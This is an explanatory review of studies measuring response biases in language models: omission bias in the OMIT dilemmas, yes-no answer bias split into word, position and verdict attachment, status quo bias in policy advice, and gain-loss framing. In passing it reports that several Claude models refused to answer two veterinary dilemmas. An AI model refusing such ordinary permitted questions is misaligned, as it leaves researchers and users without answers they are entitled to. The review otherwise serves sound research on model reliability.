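In the main test, the omission bias rate ranged from 0.063 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.550 for Gemma 3 12B. Despite its low rate, Gemini was sensitive to the framing. It favored different outcomes in the two frames in 29 percent of pairs, mostly because it recommended acting in both.

Some of these reversals could be random, since Lee and colleagues do not report how often the models change their answers when the same question is repeated. But randomness alone would produce about as many pairs of "yes" as pairs of "no". Gemma 3 12B gave 55 percent and 1 percent, so it clearly leaned toward inaction or toward the word "no". GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 show no such lean, so many of their reversals could be random.

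The larger model had a lower omission bias rate in each of the three families that Lee and colleagues compared. The rate fell from 55 to 30 percent in Gemma, from 49 to 11 percent in Llama, and from 27 to 17 percent in Qwen. Two sizes per family are too few to establish a general law, and Lee and colleagues do not claim one. The models may also differ in their training.

### Contested scenarios raise the rate

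OMIT's average rate of omission bias depends heavily on which scenarios are used. Across the eight main models, the bias appeared in about 30 percent of the 218 selected pairs, 17 percent of a random sample from all 657, and 12 percent of a random sample from the pairs not selected. For the five additional models, the figures were 17, 8 and 6 percent.

Lee and colleagues present this difference as evidence that their selection works. When they instead chose the longest scenarios, the rate did not reliably rise, and choosing those with the most kinds of harm raised it only slightly. A set of difficult cases is useful for comparing models, but its 30 percent average gives little indication of how often users would encounter the bias. The 17 percent figure is also limited in this way, because Scherrer and colleagues designed those scenarios to be ambiguous.

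Suppose a model's preference for euthanizing the deer has strength s and its tendency toward inaction has strength c. If the two combine additively, the log-odds of acting are s − c in the action frame and −s − c in the omission frame. A model that always gives its more probable answer will then answer "no" to both whenever c is greater than |s|, which is more likely in contested scenarios because the preference is weak.

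Suppose c is 1. With a weak preference of s = 0.5, the log-odds are −0.5 and −1.5, so the model answers "no" twice. With a stronger preference of s = 2, they are 1 and −3, so it answers "yes" and then "no", and its answers don't reveal the pull toward inaction. The same pull therefore produces more omission bias when the model has no strong preference between the outcomes.

This could also explain part of the difference between small and large models. A larger model might have a weaker bias toward inaction, or the same bias and stronger preferences between the outcomes. The omission bias rate can't distinguish these possibilities.

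### A pull toward "no" can look like omission bias

In OMIT, "no" always means not acting. Lee and colleagues wrote both questions in the form "Will you do this?", where "this" is either starting something or stopping it. A model that tends to answer "no" regardless of the action will therefore seem to have omission bias. In the calculation above, c would be the sum of a bias toward inaction and a bias toward the word "no", which OMIT cannot separate.

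Lee and colleagues do not control for a tendency to answer "no", although the study that inspired their design reported one. None of their questions makes "yes" the answer that favors inaction.

The prompts below extend the roommate example to show what a control would look like. In the first two, the user is already on the call. In the last two, the call has not started and the user is sitting with the roommate.

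| Situation | Question | Model that always prefers inaction | Model that always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | No | No |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call instead of helping? | Yes | No |
| With the roommate | Do you leave to join the call? | No | No |
| With the roommate | Do you stay instead of joining the call? | Yes | No |

OMIT contains only questions like the first and third, for which the two models give identical answers. Questions like the second and fourth would distinguish the models. For the deer, these would be whether the driver will leave the deer alone and whether the driver will let the friend go ahead.

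Results from two models hint that some of OMIT's omission bias is a preference for the word "no". GPT-4o, the exception to the yes-no bias in the earlier version of Cheung and colleagues' paper, said "yes" to both versions of a dilemma in OMIT slightly more often than it said "no" to both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the largest overall pull toward "no" without extended reasoning in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, almost never said "yes" to both in OMIT. However, the tests used different questions, and two models are too few to show how much of the omission bias comes from this preference.

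Cheung and colleagues' evidence for omission bias is less vulnerable to this problem because they also reversed the question while keeping the physical action the same. This let them report a preference for inaction separately from a preference for answering "no".

### Four prompts meant to reduce the bias

Lee and colleagues tested whether different instructions would make the eight main models more consistent. The table gives the average percentage of pairs with each result.

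| Instruction | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0 | 6.2 | 63.7 |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0 | 14.3 | 71.7 |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, then answer again | 40.4 | 5.3 | 54.3 |
| Answer, imagine the other frame, then answer again | 56.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7 | 11.1 | 68.2 |

Thinking step by step halved omission bias but more than doubled action bias, so models still favored different outcomes in 28 percent of pairs. The two biases averaged 14.0 and 14.3 percent across models, but individual models differed. Gemma 3 12B went from almost never answering "yes" to both versions to doing so in 23 percent of pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B still leaned strongly toward "no". Llama 3.1 70B became less consistent, favoring the same outcome in 75 percent of pairs, down from 84 percent.

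The results of prompting models to state a principle first depend heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, whose omission bias rose from 49 to 90 percent. The average for the other seven models fell from 27 to 11 percent, about the same as with step-by-step thinking.

Two of the prompts made omission bias more common. One of them, which asked models to imagine the other frame, raised the rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash from 6 to 68 percent. Both prompts required a tentative answer first, and Lee and colleagues suggest that models then stick with an initial answer that favors inaction. The two more successful prompts let models consider the moral issues before answering.

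In one such case, a doctor learns that a colleague is illegally giving vital medicine to poor patients for free. Answering directly, Llama 3.1 70B would neither file a report nor withdraw one already in progress. When it reasoned step by step, it gave weight to the patients' need for the medicine in both versions. It then declined to file a report and withdrew the one in progress, which protected the supply of medicine both times.

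Lee and colleagues think that considering principles produces this improvement, but their own check only partly supports this. They examined the step-by-step reasoning in 517 cases where a model had originally answered "no" twice. In 270 of these the model became consistent, in 174 it still answered "no" twice, and in 73 it switched to "yes" twice. Language about principles, duties or ethical theories appeared in 61 percent of the cases that became consistent, 45 percent of those that did not change, and 62 percent of those that switched to "yes" twice. Such language was therefore more common when answers changed, but about equally common whether or not the change was an improvement.

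### Existing and new policies

In public policy, doing nothing usually means keeping the policy already in force. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study in which Wynes, Shah and Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested whether chatbots favor existing policies. In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asked whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but advised keeping it when it was already in place and the staffer asked about repealing it.

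The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They presented each as a new plan and as an existing one, and varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 percent in steps of one percentage point. This produced 28,800 replies from six chatbots. Another AI model classified each reply as supportive, opposed or unclear, and one of the researchers checked a sample.

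The chatbots supported existing plans about 70 percent of the time and new ones about 34 percent. ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of support were on average 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the reported figure presumably comes from a statistical model that accounts for other differences between the prompts. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2 percent of the variation.

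Another model had to sort the replies, which suggests that the chatbots answered in their own words. If so, a habit of choosing "no" from two permitted answers is a weaker explanation here than in OMIT. The habit may still contribute, because answering "no" preserves the current situation whether the question is about introducing a policy or repealing it.

The researchers found no strong sign of status quo bias in recommendations about recipes or home heating. The chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, but the researchers call that result tentative. A preference for existing policies is easier to defend than a preference for one answer word. Repealing a policy can disrupt people who have adapted to it, and its existence may show that someone has already judged the trade-off worthwhile.

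### Whether choosing inaction twice is a mistake

Philosophers who think killing is worse than letting die often hold, more generally, that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. A driver who accepts this distinction might refuse to order the deer's death but see no duty to stop a friend from killing it. If it matters morally who acts, the two frames describe different situations, and answering "no" to both can be a principled choice.

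Another difference that could matter is that, in the omission frame, someone has often already decided what to do. Lee and colleagues did not let that person be the agent's superior, because a model might then answer "no" out of obedience. But they allowed the decision to come from friends, colleagues and institutions such as hospital ethics committees. It could be reasonable for a model not to overrule a committee that has considered the case, even if the model would not have recommended the same course itself.

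These defenses work better for some pairs than for others. In another OMIT example, someone who is short of money has promised to repay an old debt to a relative who is now rich. The action frame asks whether to start the repayment, and the omission frame asks whether to cancel a transfer already scheduled. Answering "no" to both means breaking the promise when no transfer is scheduled and keeping it when one is. The distinction between doing and allowing harm does little to justify this pattern, because the promise requires repayment in both cases.

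The distinction also can't easily explain all of Cheung and colleagues' results. A rule against doing harm should make a model reluctant to act when acting would break it, but the models preferred inaction even when acting broke no moral rule. The distinction can't justify the yes-no bias either. Someone who objects to leaving the call should say "no" to leaving and "yes" to staying, since both answers recommend the same conduct.

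To decide whether a model's choice of inaction in both versions of a dilemma is principled, researchers would need to vary whether acting harms anyone and whether "yes" means acting or not acting. They would still face a moral choice. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that correcting a model's biases requires someone to decide which ones it should have. Few people would defend advice that depends on whether "yes" or "no" stands for acting, but training a model to ignore the difference between acting and not acting would commit it to one side of a long-standing dispute in ethics.

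## Yes-or-no wording: separating the word, the position and the verdict

Some language models answer "no" both when asked whether they approve of an act and when asked whether they oppose it. A person could honestly give both answers, since it is possible to neither approve of nor oppose something. But some models answer "no" to nearly every question of both kinds, even about acts they elsewhere rate as clearly acceptable or clearly wrong. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) describes the opposite pattern outside moral dilemmas, in a model that grades texts and answers "yes" both to a statement and to its negation.

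One pair of questions can't show why a model answers "no" to both. If the prompt ends with "answer yes or no", "no" is a particular word, the last option and a rejection of whatever the question proposes. A bias toward any one of these would produce "no" both times. Repeating the questions doesn't help much, because many models give the same answer to the same prompt almost every time.

*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) uses tests designed to separate the three causes. The current version, retitled *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, covers ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them at several levels of reasoning. Between June and August 2026, the models gave 1.35 million answers about twenty dilemmas, nineteen of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' study of yes-no bias. The main analysis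 leaves out two veterinary dilemmas, which several Claude models refused to answer.

### Rating the acts on a scale

The first test measures a model's stance without using "yes" or "no". The model rates how acceptable an act is and, in a separate conversation, how acceptable the alternative is. The stance, written θ (theta), is the first rating minus the second and ranges from −1 to +1. If a model rates sacrificing one person to save several at 8 out of 10 and refusing to do so at 3 out of 10, its stance is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The model favors the act with the better overall consequences when θ is positive and the moral rule against that act when θ is negative.

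The format of a rating scale can also affect the ratings, so Huang asked for each pair of ratings in several ways. The scale ran to 10 or to 100, and high numbers meant either approval or disapproval. The question was whether the act was acceptable, whether it was right, or whether someone should do it. Each prompt covered either the act or its alternative, which makes 24 prompts per dilemma, and θ is an average over all of them.

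*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) compared binary answers with continuous ratings on value statements and on the sentiment of texts. Models gave more negative judgments in the binary format, which was an independent reason to prefer ratings.

The ratings were fairly stable. The typical spread between equivalent versions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. By comparison, GPT-5.5's stances ranged from −0.98 to +0.86 across the dilemmas. For the median configuration, about 90 percent of the variance between versions came from the change of format and 10 percent from random differences between repeated answers.

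A scale can also be stable because it measures very little. In the first version of the study, Nemotron, a small open model, rated almost every dilemma near the midpoint. Its ratings varied only moderately between formats, but they barely distinguished between dilemmas. Huang therefore also checked whether each model's ratings differed from one dilemma to the next.

### Separating the answer word from its position

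The second test returns to "yes" and "no" but changes the question's verb and the order of the answers. Let p₊ be the probability that an answer favors the act when the question asks whether the model approves of it. Let p₋ be the probability that an answer favors the act when the question asks whether the model opposes it. The favorable answer is "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Two numbers then summarize the pair:

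z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z is the stance estimated from the yes-or-no answers, and b is the bias toward "yes" (if positive) or "no" (if negative). A model that always answers "no" has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so z is 0 and b is −1.

Suppose p₊ is 0.4 and p₋ is 0.9. The model answers "yes" 40 percent of the time when asked whether it approves of the act, and "no" 90 percent of the time when asked whether it opposes the act. Then z is 0.3, so the model leans toward the act, and b is −0.5, so it has a strong bias toward "no". If both questions are asked equally often, only 25 percent of its answers are "yes". Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model leans against the act.

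Huang calculated b once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first. The average of the two values is the part of b due to the answer word, and half their difference is the part due to position.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a b of −0.91 when "yes" came first, which means it answered "yes" only about 5 percent of the time across both questions. Of that −0.91, the word accounts for −0.70 and its position for −0.21. The same numbers imply a b of −0.48 when "no" came first, or "yes" about 26 percent of the time. Swapping the order of the two words therefore made "yes" about five times as common, but the model still preferred "no".

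The exact split for this model is less certain than its decimal places imply, because many replies contained no usable answer. When "yes" came first, at least 96 percent of replies were usable. When "no" came first, 74 percent were usable for the "approve" question and 56 percent for the "oppose" question. Huang compared only complete sets of four answers, so the analysis covers 43 percent of the planned sets. If the model would have answered differently in the missing cases, the shares attributed to word and position would change.

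Huang also reran Cheung and colleagues' pair of questions with a standardized answer instruction. When "yes" came first, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" to both questions 94 percentage points more often than it answered "yes" to both. When "no" came first, the gap fell to 22 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell only from 94 to 79 points. Much of the apparent preference for "no" can therefore be a preference for the last option in one model but not in another.

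### Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels

The −0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still come from a bias toward the word "no", a bias toward rejecting what the question proposes, or both, because "no" always rejects the proposal. The third test gives these answers arbitrary labels, such as A and B, and changes which label stands for which answer. The table shows how two models that ignore the dilemma would respond.

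| Question | A stands for | B stands for | Model that always picks A | Model that always affirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | Yes | No | Approves | Approves |
| Do you approve? | No | Yes | Does not approve | Approves |
| Do you oppose? | Yes | No | Opposes | Opposes |
| Do you oppose? | No | Yes | Does not oppose | Opposes |

Each row appears with both orders of the labels, which makes eight prompts. Averaging over all eight cancels out any preference for a label or a position, as well as any real opinion about the act. The remainder is *verdict attachment*, a tendency to affirm or reject whatever the question proposes. It equals the share of affirming answers minus the share of rejecting ones. Survey researchers call a similar tendency in people *acquiescence*.

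The next table gives the results without extended reasoning, except for the two Gemini models, which Huang tested only at a high reasoning setting. Negative values mean a pull toward "no" in the first two numeric columns, toward the last option in the third, and toward rejecting in the fourth.

| Model | b with "yes" first | Answer word | Position | Verdict attachment (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
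| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
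| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

The four Claude models at the top strongly favored the word "no" and the last position, but with neutral labels they affirmed about as often as they rejected. GPT-5.6 Luna's yes-or-no answers looked almost unbiased, so a test with only "yes" and "no" would have missed its tendency to affirm. With neutral labels, it affirmed 71 percent of the time, including when this meant both approving of an act and opposing it.

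Luna's verdict attachment was positive with all five pairs of labels in this design (letters, numbers, plus and minus signs, Chinese words for yes and no, and "I do" and "I do not") and at all three reasoning settings, so its result does not depend on the letters. The values ranged from +0.16 to +0.42. Claude Sonnet 5's verdict attachment was less consistent, at about +0.25 with letters and numbers but −0.10 with plus and minus signs.

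It is unclear why Luna affirms so often with neutral labels but not with "yes" and "no". A bias toward the word "no" could cancel its tendency to affirm, although Luna had almost no bias toward the Chinese word for "no" and favored "I do" over "I do not". The instructions assigning an answer to each label may instead change how the model interprets the question. The tests also differed in the number of wordings, with one per dilemma in the neutral-label test and twelve in the yes-or-no test.

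Models can strongly favor one arbitrary label over another regardless of what the labels stand for, so neutral labels need counterbalancing too. Claude Opus 5 favored B over A by 0.32 but had no clear preference between 1 and 2. Across thirteen pairs of labels, the preference generally grew as the labels came closer to real words for yes and no, though mainly in the Claude models.

### A different way of reversing the question

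Huang reversed each question by changing the verb "approve" to "oppose". Cheung and colleagues rewrote the question to ask about the opposite course of action. Neither method produces an exact logical opposite, so Huang repeated the tests with fully rewritten questions on three models without extended reasoning.

Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters, from +0.38 to +0.07 with numbers, and from +0.39 to +0.13 with plus and minus signs. All three lower values were compatible with zero. At the same time, a pull toward the word "no" grew from almost nothing (−0.03) to −0.29. The two Claude models became slightly more extreme. With "yes" first, b went from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5.

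These changes are too large to be noise. When Luna received the same prompts again 3 to 14 days later, about 14 percent of its answers changed, but its average stance moved by only 0.001. Luna's tendency to affirm is therefore reliable for questions about approving and opposing, but it is weak evidence of a general habit of agreeing. The Claude models' preference for "no" appeared with both ways of reversing the question, so it is better supported.

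### What changed between the two versions of the study

The title of the first version attributed the yes-no bias to answer order and wording, "not shifts in moral judgment." For that version, Huang gave the yes-or-no and neutral-label tests to five leading models and found essentially no verdict attachment in any of them, although the estimates for Claude Haiku 4.5 were imprecise. Huang concluded that the bias follows the printed answer, not the act of rejecting.

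All five models are also in the current version, and their results with letters still support that conclusion, apart from a small tendency to affirm in GPT-5.5 without reasoning. The conclusion failed when Huang added other models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Luna, which have the three highest values in the last column above. There was already a sign of this in the first version, where Nemotron, one of two small open models, had a verdict attachment of +0.26 with letters.

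The other half of the title is better supported. A model that affirms both "approve" and "oppose" expresses no consistent moral view, so it hasn't changed its view between the two questions. Verdict attachment is a third response bias, alongside those for word and position, and it doesn't show what the model thinks of the act.

### Why close cases are the most sensitive

As with omission bias, a pull toward "no" changes more answers when a model has no strong preference. Huang describes this with a formula that connects the ratings from the first test to the yes-or-no answers:

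p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. *Susceptibility*, m, is how far the wording pushes the model along its own rating scale. The formula adds m for the "approve" question and subtracts it for the "oppose" question, so a negative m means a pull toward "no". *Decisiveness*, s, controls how sharply the answers change as the stance moves away from zero. A smaller s means a more decisive model.

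The values m = −0.1 and s = 0.2 are close to those that Huang estimated for the effect of the answer word on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning. They give these probabilities:

| Stance (θ) | Favors the act when asked about approving (p₊) | Favors the act when asked about opposing (p₋) | Bias (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 62% | −0.24 |
| 0.3 | 73% | 88% | −0.15 |
| 0.8 | 97% | 99% | −0.02 |

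The push is the same size in every row. It reverses which verdict is more likely at a tie, but changes almost nothing at a stance of 0.8. This difference also matters when judging explanations that never mention the wording.

This makes a small average bias hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash had only three of 18 dilemmas near a tie, so its low score could mean either that it resists the wording or that most of its verdicts were too one-sided for the wording to change. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning is a better example of resistance, because 17 of its 18 dilemmas were near a tie and the answer word still had no detectable effect. But the margin of error on its estimated susceptibility, −0.03, was wide enough to include an effect like Sonnet 4.6's.

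Decisiveness is different from temperature. Huang could check this in two small open models, Nemotron and Qwen3.6, because their answer probabilities are accessible. Both picked their answers as expected at a temperature of about 1, while s was about 0.3. Extended reasoning roughly halved s without changing the temperature.

To test the formula, Huang predicted how Claude Haiku 4.5 would answer ten new dilemmas, using the model's ratings of them and the values of m and s from the original set. The predicted averages were −0.44 for the word and −0.37 for position, and the observed averages were −0.49 and −0.32. These are close, but they only weakly support the formula, because reusing the old average for position, −0.33, would have given a better prediction. The predictions for individual dilemmas were also poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. The formula is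 a useful summary of why close cases are sensitive, but users can't yet rely on it to predict which particular verdicts the wording will change.

### Extended reasoning has uneven effects

Reasoning before answering reduced the bias in some models and left it in place or increased it in others. The table compares each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings. It leaves out the Gemini models, which had only one setting, and Claude Sonnet 5, which wrote no reasoning in 99 percent of its replies even when the setting allowed it.

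| Model | Answer word | Position | Verdict attachment (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.70 to −0.15 | −0.21 to −0.07 | +0.04 to −0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.40 to −0.28 | −0.33 to −0.14 | +0.04 to −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.22 to −0.06 | −0.09 to +0.02 | +0.05 to −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.15 to −0.16 | −0.13 to −0.02 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.03 to −0.04 | −0.02 to 0.00 | +0.10 to +0.03 |
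| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 to +0.10 | 0.00 to +0.01 | +0.22 to +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.03 to −0.02 | −0.05 to −0.08 | +0.42 to +0.22 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 improved the most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 no longer showed a position effect but still favored the word "no". In GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning introduced a preference for "yes", which was larger at the low setting (+0.18) than at the high one. Luna's verdict attachment fell by about half.

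Bias can also persist in close cases when the average falls. At an exact tie, the bias in the formula depends only on the ratio m / s. For the answer word, reasoning cut Haiku 4.5's susceptibility by 59 percent, but s fell by a similar proportion, so the ratio barely moved (−1.11 to −1.21). Haiku became more decisive, so fewer dilemmas were close enough for the word to matter, but when its stance was exactly balanced, the word mattered about as much as before.

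Reasoning changed some models' moral views as well. At the highest reasoning setting, the average rating-based stance moved toward the act with the better overall consequences by 0.10 in GPT-5.5 and by 0.19 in both GPT-5.4 mini and Luna. The Claude models showed no clear shift. A change in a model's yes-or-no answers after reasoning can therefore reflect a changed view, less bias or both.

The name of a reasoning setting does not reliably indicate how much a model reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven tokens when given a budget of 8,000, and 656 at its maximum setting. Luna produced no reasoning in 61 percent of replies at its low setting. An experiment that reports only the requested setting may be comparing two conditions in which the model reasoned nearly the same amount.

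### Verdicts in the models' own words

A final test removed the rating scale and the fixed answers. The models answered twelve versions of each question in free text, choosing between the two courses of action. Two other language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then classified each reply as favoring the act, opposing it or not committing to either.

Huang collected 23,035 such replies from nine of the ten models, all except Claude Haiku 4.5. The two classifiers gave the same clear verdict for 97.5 percent of them, and disagreed only about whether the model had committed itself to a verdict. Huang also classified 120 deliberately difficult replies by hand, and almost always agreed with the classifiers on the direction of the verdict, but less often on whether there was one.

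Across dilemmas, the free-text verdicts had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings and matched the balanced yes-or-no answers equally well. The lowest correlation with the ratings was 0.77, for Luna without reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash is a useful check because its ratings were unusual. It rated the sacrificial act in one dilemma at +0.99, while most other models rated it strongly negative, and its free-text replies also supported the act.

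This agreement is good evidence that the ratings measure something beyond the habit of using a scale. However, a correlation compares only how the dilemmas rank, so two methods can rank them identically and still differ on whether a model would act in a particular case. In the first version of the study, free-text verdicts were much more one-sided than the ratings, and a mild preference on the scale often became a firm recommendation in prose.

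### Limits of the materials and the measurements

The main results come from 18 contested dilemmas, many about sacrificing some people for others, so they provide little evidence about everyday moral advice. Because Cheung and colleagues had already published most of these dilemmas, the models may have seen them during training, which could make their ratings look more orderly. Such exposure is less likely to explain the biases, since each comparison uses the same dilemma with a different question.

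The margins of error are probably somewhat too narrow because there are so few dilemmas. Huang's simulations suggest that the stated 95 percent intervals contain the true value about 90 percent of the time. This matters for the values near zero in the tables, but not for effects as large as those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Luna. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 20 of the 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting still had at least one clear bias. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting.

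The measurements can also change while a model's name stays the same. Between June and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6's measured position effect shrank from −0.18 to −0.09 on matched prompts, although a related measure of its overall bias toward "no" stayed at −0.27. Over the same period, the model began refusing the two veterinary dilemmas. Anthropic states that it does not alter a released model's weights, and Huang could not identify which part of the surrounding service had changed. Researchers may therefore need to measure a bias again before comparing it with a result from another month.

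## Gain and loss descriptions of the same outcomes

Gain-loss pairs change the description of the outcomes, whereas the earlier frame pairs changed the answer options or the question. One example is Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic problem, in which 600 people are at risk.

Saving exactly 200 of the 600 people means that the other 400 die, so both wordings describe the same programs. Each program saves 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors has no reason to prefer either one or to switch when the wording changes.

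### How prospect theory produces the reversal

Prospect theory explains why many people do switch. The version in Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik's *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) has one function for the value of an outcome and another for the weight of a probability:

v(x) = x^σ for gains, and v(x) = −(−x)^σ for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here x is the gain or loss from the reference point, and p is its probability. When σ is below 1, each additional life counts less than the one before. A γ below 1 overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. A gamble that yields x with probability p, and otherwise changes nothing, is worth w(p) × v(x).

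Ge and colleagues estimated σ at 0.87 and γ at 0.79 from people's choices between gambles. The margins of error were very wide, but these values are good enough to show how the theory works. The table applies them to the epidemic problem, with the value of 600 lives set to 1.

| Wording | Sure program | Gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | (200/600)^0.87 = 0.38 | w(1/3) = 0.35 | Sure program |
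| "Die" | −(400/600)^0.87 = −0.70 | −w(2/3) = −0.61 | Gamble |

The wording has this effect because it changes the reference point. "200 saved" suggests a comparison with everyone dying, so the survivors are a gain, while "400 die" suggests a comparison with nobody dying, so the deaths are a loss. If σ and γ were both 1, the two programs would tie under either wording.

The theory is also known for *loss aversion*, the idea that losses weigh more than equal gains. Loss aversion can't explain this reversal, because under the "die" wording it multiplies the value of both programs by the same factor.

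### Choosing between options and giving advice

Researchers have tested language models on two kinds of gain-loss task. In one, as in the epidemic problem, the model chooses between a sure option and a gamble, which are both described in terms of gains or both in terms of losses. In the other, a user asks for advice about a single action and says it has either a 60 percent chance of success or a 40 percent chance of failure.

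Loss wording can have opposite effects on these tasks. In the epidemic problem, it makes the sure loss unattractive, so people take more risk. In a request for advice, it draws attention to the possible failure of the only action being considered, so a cautious adviser is more likely to recommend against it. A model's behavior on one task therefore does not predict its behavior on the other well.

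*CogBias* (2026) cites two studies from 2024 that found framing effects in language models comparable to those in people, and sometimes larger effects in models trained to follow instructions. Three studies from 2026 give more detail on newer models.

### Six models choosing between a sure option and a gamble

Of the three, Chandramouli and Gernand's *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) is the closest to the original experiment. Its four scenarios are an outbreak that threatens 600 people, a risk to a $600,000 reserve fund, a storm that threatens 600 pieces of city equipment, and a wildfire that threatens 600 hectares of forest. The safe option saves a third for certain, while the risky one saves everything or nothing. The chance of saving everything is one in three for the outbreak and the storm, and between 10 and 50 percent for the fund and the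 wildfire.

Each scenario had a gain wording and a loss wording. The models answered each prompt 30 times without extended reasoning, with the options in random order. In some conditions, a model could first read up to two, three or four of seven information cards on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The gap in the table is the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording, averaged over the four scenarios.

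| Model | Safe choices, gain wording, no cards | Safe choices, loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 5 | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 | 28 | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 38 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83 | 23 | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 59 | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 70 | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

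Without cards, all six models shifted in the same direction as people, and four of them shifted by more than the 50 percentage points found in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The shift was smaller with cards than without in 17 of 18 comparisons, the exception being GPT-4o mini with four cards, where it was larger.

It is unclear why the cards helped. They listed mostly disadvantages of the gamble, so they may have pushed models toward the safe option, which models already chose almost every time under gain wording. Some cards also described the outcomes in the opposite wording, so models often received both frames before choosing. The prompt format differed too, because models without cards answered immediately, while the others selected cards first. The format was the same for two, three and four cards. Between two and four cards, the gap shrank in four models but grew in Qwen3 and GPT-4o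 mini.

The size of the gap also depended on the exact sentences. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario that kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording. Without cards, the gap varied between these versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. The table therefore gives rough estimates of how strongly each model responds to gains and losses in general.

A comparison with 198 students tells us little about whether people would respond similarly. After opening at most one card, the students chose the safe option in 69 percent of gain decisions and 49 percent of loss decisions. But they always saw the outbreak and the fund described as gains first, and then the storm and the wildfire described as losses, so the topic or the order could explain some or all of the difference.

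### Reasoning models and gambles with money

Ge and colleagues compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States. The models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering. They also included conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and smaller open models, some from intermediate stages of training.

The experiment used three pairs of options. In one, the choice was between an 80 percent chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500. The loss version added the word "lose", so the choice was between an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. Winning money and losing it are different outcomes, so a change between these versions is not a framing effect in the strict sense. Ge and colleagues nevertheless call this a change of frame, and they measure consistency as follows:

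frame consistency = 1 − average of |P(gain) − (1 − P(loss))|

P is the share of answers that choose a given option in each version. A consistent chooser should switch options between versions, because the option with the better average gain has the worse average loss. In the example, the gamble wins or loses 4,000 on average, while the sure option wins or loses 3,500. Someone who follows the averages takes the gamble in the gain version and the sure loss in the loss version, and gets a perfect score of 1.

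On this measure, the change had little effect on the reasoning models but a much larger effect on the conversational models. Ge and colleagues were surprised that people were closer to the reasoning models.

The formula makes this less surprising. A person who takes the sure gain but gambles to avoid the sure loss, as prospect theory predicts, also reverses and scores 1. A group that splits evenly on both versions scores 1 too. Since Ge and colleagues treated the participants as one group, the group's high score doesn't show that individual people were unaffected by gain-loss framing.

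A model that always picks the first option scores 0. The order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models, so some of their apparent sensitivity to gains and losses may come from that order.

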